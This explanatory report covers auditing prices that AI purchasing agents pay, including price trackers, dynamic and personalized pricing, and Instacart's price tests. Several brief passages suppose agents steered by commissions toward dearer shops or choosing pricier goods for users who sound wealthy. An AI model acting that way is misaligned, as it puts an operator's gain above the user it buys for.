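# Checking the prices AI agents paid: after-the-fact comparison under dynamic and personalized pricing

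## What an after-the-fact price check claims

A purchasing agent is an AI system that chooses and buys goods or bookings for a user. The user says what they want, perhaps with a budget, and the agent searches shops, picks an offer and pays for it, usually after asking for approval. A user who did none of the searching has little idea whether the price was good. They can check afterwards by looking for the same thing at a lower price, either by hand or with a price tracker, a service that keeps a history of what shops have charged. This check is easy to do and understand, but it is less reliable than it looks because shops change their prices often and sometimes show different buyers different prices.

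Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder, and the agent pays $120 for one. The next day the user sees the same grinder for $105, so the agent appears to have wasted $15.

At least five things could explain the $15 gap between the $120 the agent paid for the grinder and the $105 the user saw later. The shop may have cut its price overnight. It may have meant the $105 for other people, such as new customers, and the user saw it only because their browser was not signed in. The item may be different, such as last year's model or a refurbished one shown with the same photograph. The terms may differ, so that the $105 leaves out $12 of shipping or comes without a right of return. Or the agent may have chosen badly, meaning that this user could have bought the same grinder for $105, on the same terms, when the agent paid $120. Several causes can also combine, as when an overnight cut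 of $9 and an unlisted shipping charge of $6 add up to $15.

If the task was to buy the grinder that day, only a bad choice is the agent's fault. A user who was happy to wait might fairly ask why the agent didn't, but that is a complaint about the agent's forecasting. The figure is $15 in every case, so the user cannot tell from it alone which one happened.

### The benchmark price and the counterfactual price

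A price check is a subtraction: the paid price minus a benchmark price, which is whatever price the checker has picked for comparison. For the grinder, that is $120 − $105 = $15. What the user wants to know is the paid price minus the counterfactual price, meaning what this buyer could actually have paid at that moment had the agent chosen differently. Call that second difference the loss. Then

price gap = loss + (counterfactual price − benchmark price)

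and the part in brackets is the error of the check. If the shop cut its price overnight and nobody sold the grinder for less than $120 on the day, the counterfactual price was $120, the loss was zero, and the whole $15 is error. The trouble is that the checker sees only the left-hand side.

The counterfactual price is hard to recover because usually nobody records it. A receipt shows only the price paid. The offers the agent passed over appeared on pages that shops generated for a single visit, and they are lost unless the agent or the shop saved them. Repeating the search the next day is a new request, so it doesn't recover the original offers. Even newer payment systems mostly document the purchase. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment tool for agents, each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet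 to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. That record establishes the $120 price, but the rejected offers would need a separate log.

A price check also depends on which alternatives count. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares instructing an AI buyer to writing a contract, because nobody can spell out in advance what they would prefer across every possible choice. If the user asked for "a good grinder" and the agent paid $15 more for a sturdier one, whether the cheaper grinder belongs in the comparison depends on wishes the user never stated. In the autumn of 2026, the card network Visa told 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips for each agent. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Some agents never asked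 whether the television had to work for gaming. An agent that buys the wrong television at the lowest price on the market will still pass a price check.

A check can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the user blames an agent that chose well. This would happen if every shop charged at least $120 on Monday and one of them dropped its price to $105 on Tuesday. In a miss, the user is satisfied with an agent that chose badly. Suppose that on Monday a second shop had the identical grinder for $100, with the same delivery and returns, and raised its price to $120 that night. On Tuesday the user would find $120 everywhere and not realize that the agent had overpaid by $20.

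Ignoring small gaps reduces false alarms but also hides real losses. A user who ignores gaps under $20 will no longer accuse the agent over an overnight price cut of $15, but will also overlook every real loss of that size. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To reduce both, the checker needs a benchmark closer to the counterfactual price.

### Why one product has several prices

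How far off a benchmark is depends partly on how the shop sets its prices. Three pricing practices are relevant, and people often conflate them in public debate.

Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time, for everyone, as demand, stock or rivals' prices change. Airlines do it as a departure approaches, and Uber does it at rush hour. The data company Decodo tracked price changes in 2025 on products from electronics to clothing, and about half of the American changes it recorded were cuts, according to Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*. If that holds for the goods an agent buys, a user who checks again after one price change will find a lower price about half the time, however well the agent chose. How often prices change varies a great deal by trade. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, which sells technology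 to retailers, told the same reporters that changing prices through the day remains "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise. The next morning's price may therefore be a decent benchmark for a bag of flour but useless for a flight.

Personalized pricing means setting a price or discount using data about the individual buyer, such as location, income or browsing history. Critics call it surveillance pricing. Nobody seems to know how common it is. The best-known American figure comes from a January 2025 staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which found that firms selling tools that can tailor prices and promotions had at least 250 clients. That figure does not show that 250 companies charged people different prices. Durbin and D'Innocenzio also describe a disputed case in which California prosecutors sued the retailer Target in 2022,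 alleging that its app showed shoppers lower prices before they entered a store and higher prices once they were inside. Target paid $5 million to settle and accepted a ban on using location technology to raise prices, but maintained that it had not personalized prices and that prices vary across stores and channels. Whichever account is right, a user at home who checked the price an agent had paid in the store would have been comparing two different things.

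A price test shows buyers different prices at random to measure how they respond. The grocery delivery company Instacart said it had been running such tests after shoppers were found to be seeing different prices for identical products at the same stores. From outside, a price test looks just like personalized pricing. Two neighbours who see different prices on their phones can't tell whether the shop used their data or assigned the prices at random.

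The three require different precautions in a price check. For dynamic pricing, it is enough in principle to collect the benchmark price at the same minute as the purchase. Personalized pricing also requires the same buyer, which is difficult because the purchase itself changes what the shop knows about the buyer, who is now a returning customer. In a price test, even a near-identical buyer at the same minute is not enough, because the shop may have randomly assigned the two buyers to different price groups. The agent could not have moved its user into the cheaper group, so that group's price doesn't show what the user could have paid at that shop, and faulting the agent for the difference would be a false alarm.

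A law could help a little by making shops disclose which practice they are using. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set a price. A user who saw this notice would know not to take a friend's price as the benchmark, but would still lack a better one. Swant (2026), in *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws*, found it unclear whether the law covers prices that a shop's computers send directly to an agent, since a human may never see the notice.

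Those machine-to-machine prices are likely to matter more. In January 2026 Google released the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard through which agents can fetch a retailer's live prices. Swant describes those prices as depending on inventory, discounts and loyalty data, so a price may depend on both the time and the buyer. Google told its critics that the standard only keeps the prices in its AI tools in line with retailers' own listings, and that it forbids merchants to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. If Google enforces that rule, it protects the user from a markup for shopping through Google, but the user may still pay more for the grinder than another retailer charges.

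### Commissions

So far the agent has been at worst careless, but it or its operator may also have an interest in which shop gets the sale. A commission is a payment from a seller to whoever sent the buyer, such as the affiliate fee a website earns when a reader follows its link and buys. Suppose the shop charging $120 pays a 5% commission and the shop charging $105 pays none. The agent's operator then earns $6 from the purchase that costs the user an extra $15. Even if both shops pay 5%, the operator earns $6.00 from the more expensive purchase and $5.25 from the cheaper one. These sums are small, but an operator collects them on every sale, and it can steer purchases without instructing the agent to overcharge anyone, by deciding which shops the agent searches or in what order their offers arrive.

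OpenAI's first attempt at selling inside ChatGPT shows how indirect the link can be. In September 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy without leaving the chat and charged merchants a fee on those sales. OpenAI said the fee did not affect its product results. But Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that when several merchants sold the same product, the factors OpenAI considered in choosing which to show included "whether Instant Checkout is enabled". A shop that used Instant Checkout could therefore be favored over an equally cheap shop that didn't, even if the fee was never considered. Users also like a quick checkout, and a price check cannot distinguish that reason for the rule from the commercial one.

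Some agents belong to a shop, which has an interest in the sale itself. Walmart reported that users of Sparky, its shopping assistant, spent 35% more per order than the average customer, and Wahba cites this figure as a sign of promise for retailers. The figure is poor evidence that Sparky steers customers, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help.

An agent can also pay a bad price without earning a commission. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports that in simulated shops where no one paid the agent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by now an old model, missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical listings about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. A commission is a reason to look harder at an agent's choices, but it doesn't establish why the agent made any particular one.

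### Which agents can buy things in late 2026

Several of the services that launched in 2025 have since changed or gone. OpenAI stepped back from Instant Checkout in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), the first version had not been flexible enough, and merchants could now use their own checkouts instead. ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says it is open at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a fingerprint. The agent then pays with a stand-in card number. Constantin relays a CNBC report that OpenAI currently takes no cut of these purchases, so the payment itself does not create the conflict over commissions.

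Google has two easily confused arrangements, Universal Cart and agentic checkout. Universal Cart, which opened in the United States on 15 October 2026, lets users collect products from several retailers in Google's search engine and Gemini app and pay through Google Pay, while each retailer remains the seller (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*). The user still does most of the choosing. Agentic checkout is closer to a purchasing agent. The user tracks a product, and when it reaches the desired price, Google asks for confirmation and then buys it. According to Google's help page, the purchase goes through only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed.

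That cap protects the user from a last-minute increase, but a better deal may still have existed. Google says that agentic checkout does not currently support promo codes or loyalty rewards, so using it can prevent the user from getting a better deal. A user with a 10% code could have bought the $120 grinder for $108 on the shop's own site. An agent confined to agentic checkout could have avoided that $12 loss only by telling the user to buy the grinder themselves.

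Sellers disagree about how much to let AI agents do. The shopping channel QVC lets an agent carry a purchase through to payment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Tapestry offers its goods through Google's AI tools, but an agent cannot check out on Tapestry's own site. Amazon is developing its own agent and blocks all others. United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets.

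These refusals affect which price to use as the benchmark. Many users would look on Amazon first, since PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. But if the $105 grinder is on Amazon and the agent cannot buy there, $120 may have been the best price it could get. Buying at that price was reasonable if the user wanted the grinder bought and delivered, but a user who wanted the lowest price would have preferred a message with a link to Amazon.

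Most of these systems still show the user the total before payment. That will probably change, since OpenAI expects people to eventually delegate whole purchases, within limits on spending, category or time period. Such a limit is a much weaker test than a price check, because a $150 cap on kitchen goods would allow both the $105 grinder and the $120 one.

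## How Keepa and CamelCamelCamel record Amazon prices

If a coffee grinder costs $120 on Friday and $105 on Saturday, a price tracker should show whether the shop cut its price overnight. The usual trackers for Amazon are CamelCamelCamel and Keepa. CamelCamelCamel, a free website with a browser extension, has charted Amazon prices since 2008. Keepa, made by a German company of the same name, draws similar charts and also sells the data behind them. Both can give a benchmark price for the day of the purchase, which a search the next morning cannot. The reliability of that benchmark depends on where the tracker got the price and how recently it had checked.

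### Building a price history

Trackers file Amazon prices by ASIN, a ten-character code in the address of each product page. Each color or size of a product usually has its own ASIN. Keepa keeps a separate history for every ASIN on every national Amazon site it covers. Anyone checking a purchase should take the ASIN from the order itself, because Amazon sometimes redirects shoppers from a sold-out black version to a red one, which can have a different price.

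The tracker can then request a price from a data feed that Amazon runs, read it from the public product page, or have its users' browsers read the page.

The feed is for websites that send customers to Amazon in return for a commission, and Amazon replaced it this year. Amazon's *Use Case Scenarios of Product Advertising API* gave 15 May 2026 as the end date for the old version, which no longer accepts requests, according to Amazon's *PA-API 5 Deprecation Notice*. Its replacement, the Creators API, has the same functions but a different login procedure, according to Amazon's *Migrating to Creators API from Product Advertising API*. The change applied to every user of the feed, not just price trackers, and any tracker that relied on the old version had to rebuild its connection.

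Access to the feed depends on the sales a website generates. Keywordrush's *Amazon PA-API “AssociateNotEligible” Error* quotes an Amazon rule that a website lost access to the old feed after 30 consecutive days without qualifying sales, and describes a newer error message that cited a requirement of ten sales in 30 days. According to OpenWeb Ninja's *Best Amazon APIs 2026*, a guide from a company that sells a rival data service, the new feed also requires affiliate sales and leaves out third-party sellers' offers. If so, a tracker using only the new feed would miss a cheaper third-party seller on the same product page.

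Keepa also collects data through its browser extension. *Data exfiltration in Keepa Price Tracker* (2021) decoded the messages between Keepa's server and the extension, which then had at least two million users. The server sent the extension the address of an Amazon page, with rules for picking out details such as the price, the seller and the shipping terms. The extension then loaded the page in the background. One page was for an air compressor that the person running the extension had never looked at. In *Keepa extension is deceptively scraping Amazon in the background* (2025), Vilanova Martínez reported that the extension was still requesting unrelated Amazon pages. In the Chrome store, Keepa does disclose that the extension can contact Amazon on its own, and mentions features that reveal hidden prices and stock levels.

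A price check also depends on whose price the extension collects. The 2021 analysis found that Keepa tried to load these pages in a session separate from the user's own Amazon account, but the separation was not always reliable. When it works, Keepa records the price Amazon shows an anonymous visitor, without discounts for members or particular customers.

Amazon could make such collection harder. On 4 March 2026 it added rules for automated software to its contract with sellers. According to the newsletter *Tariffs Shift, AI Accelerates and Compliance Tightens*, programs must identify themselves and stop when Amazon asks. EcommerceBytes reported that sellers had two weeks to make their tools comply. These rules could affect Keepa through the sellers who use it. They don't seem to have shut Keepa down, since PyPI's *Python keepa Client Library*, a free program for reading Keepa's data, had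 a new release in October 2026 and still directs users to a Keepa subscription.

Both trackers check prices intermittently. By default, requesting a product through Keepa's data service triggers a new check if the last one is more than an hour old, according to Keepa documentation reprinted in *Get Keepa product* by Seller Assistant, which makes tools for Amazon sellers. CamelCamelCamel gives priority to products on which someone has set a price alert, though the page describing this policy dates from 2011, according to SlashGear's *Camelcamelcamel May Be Popular, But How Does It Compare*. Popular products therefore probably have more reliable price histories than obscure ones.

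Keepa stores each price history as a list of times, in minutes since the start of 2011, and prices, in cents. In an example from Python keepa Client Library's *keepa.models.backend.Product*, the time 411180 and price 4900 mean that the product cost $49.00 from 13:00 UTC on 13 October 2011. A price of −1 usually means that nobody was offering the product, but it can also mean that Amazon was hiding the price because the manufacturer sets a minimum advertised price.

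Keepa adds an entry only when a check finds that the price has changed. To find the price at a given minute, the reader takes the latest entry at or before that minute. Python keepa Client Library's *Product History and Statistics* recommends drawing these histories as step charts for this reason. If the entries are $120 on Monday and $100 on Wednesday, a sloping line between them would show $110 on Tuesday, when the recorded price was still $120.

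This saves a lot of space, but the price list omits checks that found no change. Two days at the same price might reflect 48 checks or only one. Keepa also stores the time of its latest update, which helps when checking today's price but not one from last month.

### Choosing the right series

Keepa keeps 34 series for a product, some of which, such as sales rank, are not prices. The documentation's example is the board game Catan on 9 January 2025.

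| Series | What it records | Catan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Price when Amazon itself is the seller | $25.00 |
| New | Lowest new price from any seller, Amazon included, before shipping | $25.00 |
| Used | Lowest used price, before shipping | No offer |
| List price | The higher price against which Amazon may show a discount | $54.99 |
| Lightning deal | Price in a short promotional sale | No deal |
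| Featured Offer | Price and shipping for the offer that Amazon's main purchase button selects by default | $25.00, free shipping |
| Prime exclusive | Price open only to members of Amazon's Prime program | No offer |

Picking the wrong series can make an agent appear to have overpaid even when every recorded price is correct. If a third-party seller had listed Catan for $18 plus $9 shipping, the "New" series would have fallen to $18, and an agent that paid Amazon $25 with free shipping would appear to have wasted $7, even though the third-party offer cost $27 with shipping. For a purchase through Amazon's main button, the Featured Offer series (also called the Buy Box) is the closest match. But Keepa refreshes its data on sellers' offers irregularly and less often than its other data, so this series can also be the most out of date.

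The Catan record also shows why an average is a poor benchmark. On 9 January, Amazon's price had been $25.00 since 18 December, and the average over the previous 90 days was $34.25. An agent that bought the game that day would have paid 27% less than the average and 55% less than the list price, which may be inflated. But it would have deserved little credit for the saving, because any shopper could have paid the same price on any day of the previous three weeks.

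### Discounts missing from the charts

Shoppers activate an on-page coupon by ticking a box on the product page. The discount comes off at checkout, so the displayed price does not change. CamelCamelCamel does not record these coupons. Keepa has recorded them since 15 June 2024, but separately from the price series, and it updates them only when someone requests the full set of sellers' offers. Coupons can also be brief, as in one history in Keepa's documentation, where a $4.61 discount was gone 7 hours and 24 minutes after Keepa first recorded it.

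Amazon's *Prime Exclusive Deal Pricing* tells websites to label member-only prices clearly, and Keepa records them in a separate series. Checking a Prime member's purchase against the ordinary price will miss an agent's failure to claim the member discount, and using the Prime price for a non-member will lead to faulting the agent for missing a discount the user could not get.

CamelCamelCamel's prices exclude shipping, and so do Keepa's, except in series with shipping in the name. Both trackers can also miss brief discounts. CamelCamelCamel's operators wrote in 2011 that the site could not monitor Lightning deals. Keepa has a series for them, but it can still miss an ordinary price cut that begins and ends between two checks.

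Some discounts never appear on a public page. A seller on Amazon's forum quoted a company rule that excludes "tailored coupons" from the typical price Amazon calculates for a product. If Amazon sends such a coupon to one customer, a tracker visiting anonymously cannot detect it, but the customer's agent may be able to if it has access to the account.

### SlashGear's test against old receipts

A SlashGear writer compared the trackers' prices with those of past orders from Amazon's British site. The writer had paid £19.99 for printer ink in September 2025, and Keepa showed that price. CamelCamelCamel showed £16.76 for the same date, and Honey, a coupon extension that also tracks some prices, showed £16.97. If a purchasing agent had bought the ink, a user relying on CamelCamelCamel would have concluded that it overpaid by £3.23.

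SlashGear does not establish why the figures differed. CamelCamelCamel may not have checked the product at the right time, or the writer may have bought from another seller while the chart followed Amazon's own price.

The second product was a pair of night-driving glasses priced at £16.99. Keepa was right again. CamelCamelCamel had no history for the glasses and began tracking them when the writer looked them up. Honey showed $5.99, then £9.99 after the writer refreshed the page. SlashGear also tried other products and called Keepa the clear winner, but gave figures only for these two. These results are enough to prefer Keepa when the trackers disagree, but not to estimate how often it is wrong.

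### Auditing one purchase

Amazon says its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can buy an item once its price reaches a target the user has set. Suppose that on 20 November 2026 a user asks it to buy a coffee grinder for $125 or less, and at 14:00 it pays $120 before tax, with free shipping. The next morning the user sees the grinder for $105.

The user looks up the Featured Offer series for the 90 days before the purchase. Every change in this invented history happens at 14:00 to keep the arithmetic simple.

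| Start date | Price with shipping | Days at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | $135 | 40 |
| 1 October | $120 | 10 |
| 11 October | $129 | 28 |
| 8 November | $105 | 2 |
| 10 November | $129 | 7 |
| 17 November | $120 | 3 |

The latest entry at or before the purchase is from 17 November, so the benchmark price is $120 and the price gap is zero. On this record, the agent did not overlook a lower Featured Offer. A later entry shows that Amazon cut the price to $105 at 09:00 on 21 November, 19 hours after the purchase.

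The 90-day median is the middle price when the days are ordered by price, so each price must be weighted by the number of days it lasted. The grinder cost $105 for 2 days, $120 for 13, $129 for 35 and $135 for 40. Counting up from the cheapest day, the halfway point falls at $129. A user who gave the six entries equal weight would get $124.50 instead, because the two-day sale would count as much as the forty days at $135. Keepa's own statistics give a weighted mean, here $129.83, rather than a median.

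The agent therefore paid $9 less than the median and $15 more than the 90-day low. The comparison with the median suggests that 20 November was a reasonable day to buy, since the grinder had cost $120 or less on only 15 of the 90 days. The low is a poor test of the agent, because that sale had ended ten days earlier. The audit supports only the conclusion that the user paid Amazon's public price for the default offer when that price was fairly low by recent standards. Another seller or shop may still have been cheaper.

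A gap between checks could have reversed the conclusion. The tracker might have checked the grinder at 08:00, when it cost $105, and not again until 18:00. If Amazon had raised the price to $120 at 11:30 and the agent had bought at 14:00, the chart would have shown $105 until 18:00, because a tracker can date a change only to the check that finds it. The agent would have falsely appeared to overpay by $15. When the tracker's next entry matches the receipt, as it would here, a late check is a likely explanation, and the user should look for other evidence before blaming the agent.

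A coupon that the price chart doesn't show can instead hide an overpayment. Suppose the price was $120 at 14:00, but the page offered a 15% coupon and the agent failed to tick the box. The user could have paid $102, so the loss is $18. The chart shows $120, which matches the receipt, so the agent passes the check. Checking the displayed price more often would not catch this mistake. The user would need a saved copy of the page or Keepa's coupon history, if Keepa updated it that day.

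### The price history in Amazon's own assistant

Amazon now publishes price histories itself. In 2024 it began showing 30-day histories to a limited number of American users, according to RetailWire's *Will Amazon Benefit by Showing Pricing History?* (2024). Shoppers reached them through Rufus, the assistant that Amazon renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Amazon says the feature now covers 30, 90 and 365 days and is open to all customers in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Japan. Shoppers can click a link beside the price or ask the assistant whether the price has been lower recently. Amazon says more than 100 million customers have used the feature this year.

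The feature also shows the date of the last price change, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon just upgraded its 'price history' feature*. That date alone might have cleared the agent in the grinder case if the user had looked on Saturday morning. Amazon also has an advantage over any outside tracker because it processes every price change on its site and doesn't need to check prices periodically.

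Amazon's own price charts may be incomplete despite its better access to the data. My Amazon Guy, an agency that works for Amazon sellers, compared Rufus with Keepa and published examples in which it said Rufus had missed price increases and misrepresented Prime-exclusive discounts. The agency has a stake because its clients lose sales when a discount looks smaller than it is. The examples also date from before the assistant's change of name, so Amazon may have fixed the faults since. Amazon didn't say in its announcement whether the history includes coupons, shipping or member-only prices, so a user would have to compare it with a few old receipts, as SlashGear's writer did with the other trackers.

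### How the trackers make money

CamelCamelCamel is free to use. *The Camelizer*, Cosmic Shovel's page for its browser extension, states that advertising and affiliate links support the website and that the extension contains neither. Keepa sells subscriptions, with data access starting at €49 a month. Bright Data's *Best Amazon Price Trackers of 2026* lists Keepa plans of up to €53,500 a month.

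A site that earns commissions from Amazon has a reason to help people find a good time to buy there. Faking its price charts would be risky, since anyone with old receipts could expose the fraud. The site has much less reason to mention that another shop sells the grinder for $90, because a sale there may earn it nothing. Other comparison sites that depend on commissions have the same incentive to leave out cheaper offers that earn them nothing. Keepa's subscribers pay for accurate data about Amazon, which gives Keepa a stronger reason to get Amazon's prices right but not to report other shops' prices.

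Dependence on Amazon may also affect what a website is willing to publish. In an undated forum thread, *Amazon Historical Info / EU Inventory Updates*, the operator of a site for Lego collectors said Amazon had asked by phone for CamelCamelCamel's price graphs to be removed. This is one person's account, and CamelCamelCamel still publishes its charts. But Amazon could plausibly discourage a website from showing price histories in this way, without changing the data feed.

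The conflict of interest is greatest when a user checks Alexa for Shopping against Amazon's own price history, because Amazon then runs the shop, the purchasing agent and the benchmark. Keepa is a useful second record in that case. It has some information from outside Amazon, including eBay prices, though according to its documentation, eBay listings often carry the wrong product codes. For some products, it also records a price threshold that Amazon derives from other retailers' prices. For Catan, this threshold was $25.00, the same as Amazon's price, which is modest evidence that the game was no cheaper elsewhere.

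## Instacart's price tests and the missing comparison price

A price tracker records one price for each moment, on the assumption that every visitor saw the same one. In September 2025, Instacart shoppers looking at the same eggs at the same Safeway at the same time saw five different prices. All five were current, and a tracker that checked the page once would have recorded only one of them.

Instacart sells groceries from supermarkets it doesn't own, for delivery or pickup. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, studied Instacart's prices together with the product-testing organization Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union. They published the results in December 2025 as *Same Cart, Different Price*.

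### Five prices for a dozen eggs

The researchers ran five tests in four cities (Washington, D.C., Seattle, Saint Paul and North Canton, Ohio), using two Target stores and three Safeways. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, selected the same store in the app and filled a basket with the same 18 to 20 products. At the end they took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. In the fifth test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room. The results looked the same as in the other tests, so the distance between shoppers probably didn't cause the price differences.

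The researchers received prices from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions. Many of the rest were missing items, and some showed the wrong store or box size. Leaving them out was sensible, since an 18-ounce box of Cheerios should cost more than an 8.9-ounce one.

About 74% of the products had more than one price. Among those products, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7% on average, partly because high and low prices offset each other. One shopper with the cheapest basket in the test also got the highest price for peanut butter. In Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

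Most volunteers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. The Saint Paul Target had seven such groups. A single price change during the call might have produced two groups, but it is very unlikely to have produced seven.

The study's best-known figure is a cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four. Instacart estimates that such a household spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and 7% of that is about $1,220. But the 7% is the spread between the highest and lowest basket totals, so the estimate fits a household that always gets the highest total, compared with one that always gets the lowest. That household would also have to buy all its groceries through Instacart, at stores that were running tests. If Instacart assigned prices at random and reassigned them for each new test, most households would get a mix of high and low totals.

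Some shoppers paid the same price but saw different discounts. At one Safeway, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out original price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper. Comparing receipts would show no difference in the price paid, even though the largest discount shown in the app was twice the smallest.

### Instacart's explanation

Instacart said it had assigned customers to the tests at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. It said that ten retailers were running such tests and that most customers saw the standard price. It added that food brands advertising on the platform may use data on shoppers' behavior to decide who gets a discount. The tests ran on software from Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022.

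The study's analysis is consistent with random assignment. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart could explain who saw which price, and found only small differences that could easily be chance. This is moderate evidence at best, because 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out a small effect, and the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway volunteers.

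Instacart's remark about a standard price also affects how some of the results can be interpreted. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, the test gave 38% of shoppers a discount and overcharged nobody. The North Canton baskets fit this interpretation less well, since nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals. An outsider can measure the spread in prices, but would need to know what each store would have charged without the test to tell how much of the spread was a markup.

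On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced it was immediately ending all item price tests on its platform. Retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts on different shoppers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. So two people may still pay different amounts for the same eggs if only one of them gets a coupon.

Price tests on shoppers are much older than Instacart. Amazon briefly varied DVD prices in 2000, and Swant says the test used customers' browsing data and cookies, the small files a website stores in a visitor's browser.

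### Why a later check would have found nothing

Suppose a purchasing agent had bought the eggs for $4.79 through its user's Instacart account, and the user looked them up in the same account the next morning. If Instacart had kept the account in the same price group, the user would see $4.79 again and the agent would pass the check. If Instacart had moved the account to another group, the user might see $4.28, which would look like an overnight price cut. Neither result would show that someone else could have bought the eggs for $3.99 when the agent did. The volunteers discovered the price differences only because they all checked at the same time and kept their screenshots.

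A price tracker could have landed in a different test group on each visit, and its chart would then have shown price rises and cuts that never happened.

The agent could not choose its user's price group, so even a perfect record of all five prices would not show that it was at fault. But it might have found a lower price outside Instacart. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copies Target's public prices and adds a charge for its own costs, and said it had been testing the size of that charge. A user willing to order directly from Target could have avoided the charge. For that user's basket, Target's own price at the same minute would have been a better benchmark than another Instacart customer's price, as long as the check also counted any delivery or pickup fees.

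### How many quotes would be enough

An obvious remedy is to ask for several prices at once, from different accounts. If a product has five prices and each is equally likely, one quote has a 4/5 chance of missing the lowest. If the quotes are also independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is (4/5)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (4/5)ⁿ

That gives 20% for one quote, 67% for five and 89% for ten. With the five egg prices, a single quote would average 48 cents above the lowest price, and the best of five quotes would average about 12 cents above.

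The prices in the study were not equally likely. Only 8% of shoppers saw the lowest price for Wheat Thins, so the chance that a single quote misses that price is 0.92 instead of 4/5, and finding it takes many more quotes.

| Simultaneous quotes | Chance of finding the lowest of five equally likely prices | Chance of finding the lowest Wheat Thins price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
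| 10 | 89% | 57% |
| 20 | 99% | 81% |

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Ten browser tabs signed in to one account may all be in the same price group, and would then count as only one quote. Ten friends with separate accounts would be better, but few people would arrange that to check a grocery price. A company that runs purchasing agents for many users could more easily compare the prices that different users' agents received for the same product in the same minute. It would need to handle those records carefully, since they show what each user was shopping for.

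Finding out that prices differ at all takes much less work. Two independent quotes would differ 80% of the time with five equally likely prices, and about 55% of the time for Wheat Thins. A second quote is therefore well worth getting, even though it usually won't be the lowest price. If the quotes differ, the user knows not to treat either as the market price, but matching quotes are only weak evidence of a uniform price.

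### Prices quoted to an agent

Random tests set prices without regard to who the shopper is. But a seller may be able to recognize a purchasing agent as software and quote it a price that no human visitor sees. The seller may also learn something about the user from how the agent shops.

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how much a seller could learn from a conversation with a buyer's AI agent. The agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking to an AI sales assistant, which offered five headphones priced from $49.99 to $399.99. In half of the 720 conversations, the agent had a description of its user but no budget. One user was a graduate student for whom every dollar mattered, and another was an audiophile who had spent thousands on a home stereo. In the other half, the agent had a maximum budget and was told to keep it secret. Another AI then read each conversation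 and estimated the most the user would pay.

The descriptions revealed far more than the secret budgets did. Alavi and Nozari had assigned each description a target between $50 and $500, and the estimate rose by about $100 for every extra $100 in the target, compared with only $21 for every extra $100 in a secret budget. Deleting the user's occupation, possessions and way of life from the conversations barely helped. The estimate still rose by $93, because the agent's questions were revealing enough. For example, an agent shopping for the student asked whether a better pair was worth an extra $40, which the audiophile's agent would not need to ask.

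These results probably overstate how well a real seller could do. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader, so the reader may have been unusually good at recognizing the buyer's habits. The researchers also based the targets on their own idea of what such people would pay, and a real graduate student might gladly spend $300 on headphones. The seller worked from a fixed price list, so nobody in the experiment paid more because of what the buyer revealed. Alavi and Nozari measured the information that a seller could use to personalize a price. An agent that itself picks more expensive goods for a user who sounds rich is a separate problem.

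The practical lesson for users is to tell the agent what the product must do and leave out their job and circumstances where these don't matter. However, an agent given less information about its user may choose less suitable headphones. Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions to the agent can't stop the leak and suggest, among other changes, putting an anonymizing service between the agent and the seller.

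Once sellers use agents of their own, the two sides may also disagree about what a fair price is. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent that estimates what a product is worth to the buyer and promises to leave the buyer a fixed share of that value. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and demands a share of it. A sale requires

(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate

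where η is the share the seller promises to leave and σ is the share the buyer demands. Suppose both shares are 20%. The seller's agent thinks a coffee grinder is worth $150 to the user and asks $120. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth $140 and will pay at most $112, so there is no sale, although both sides are following the same rule.

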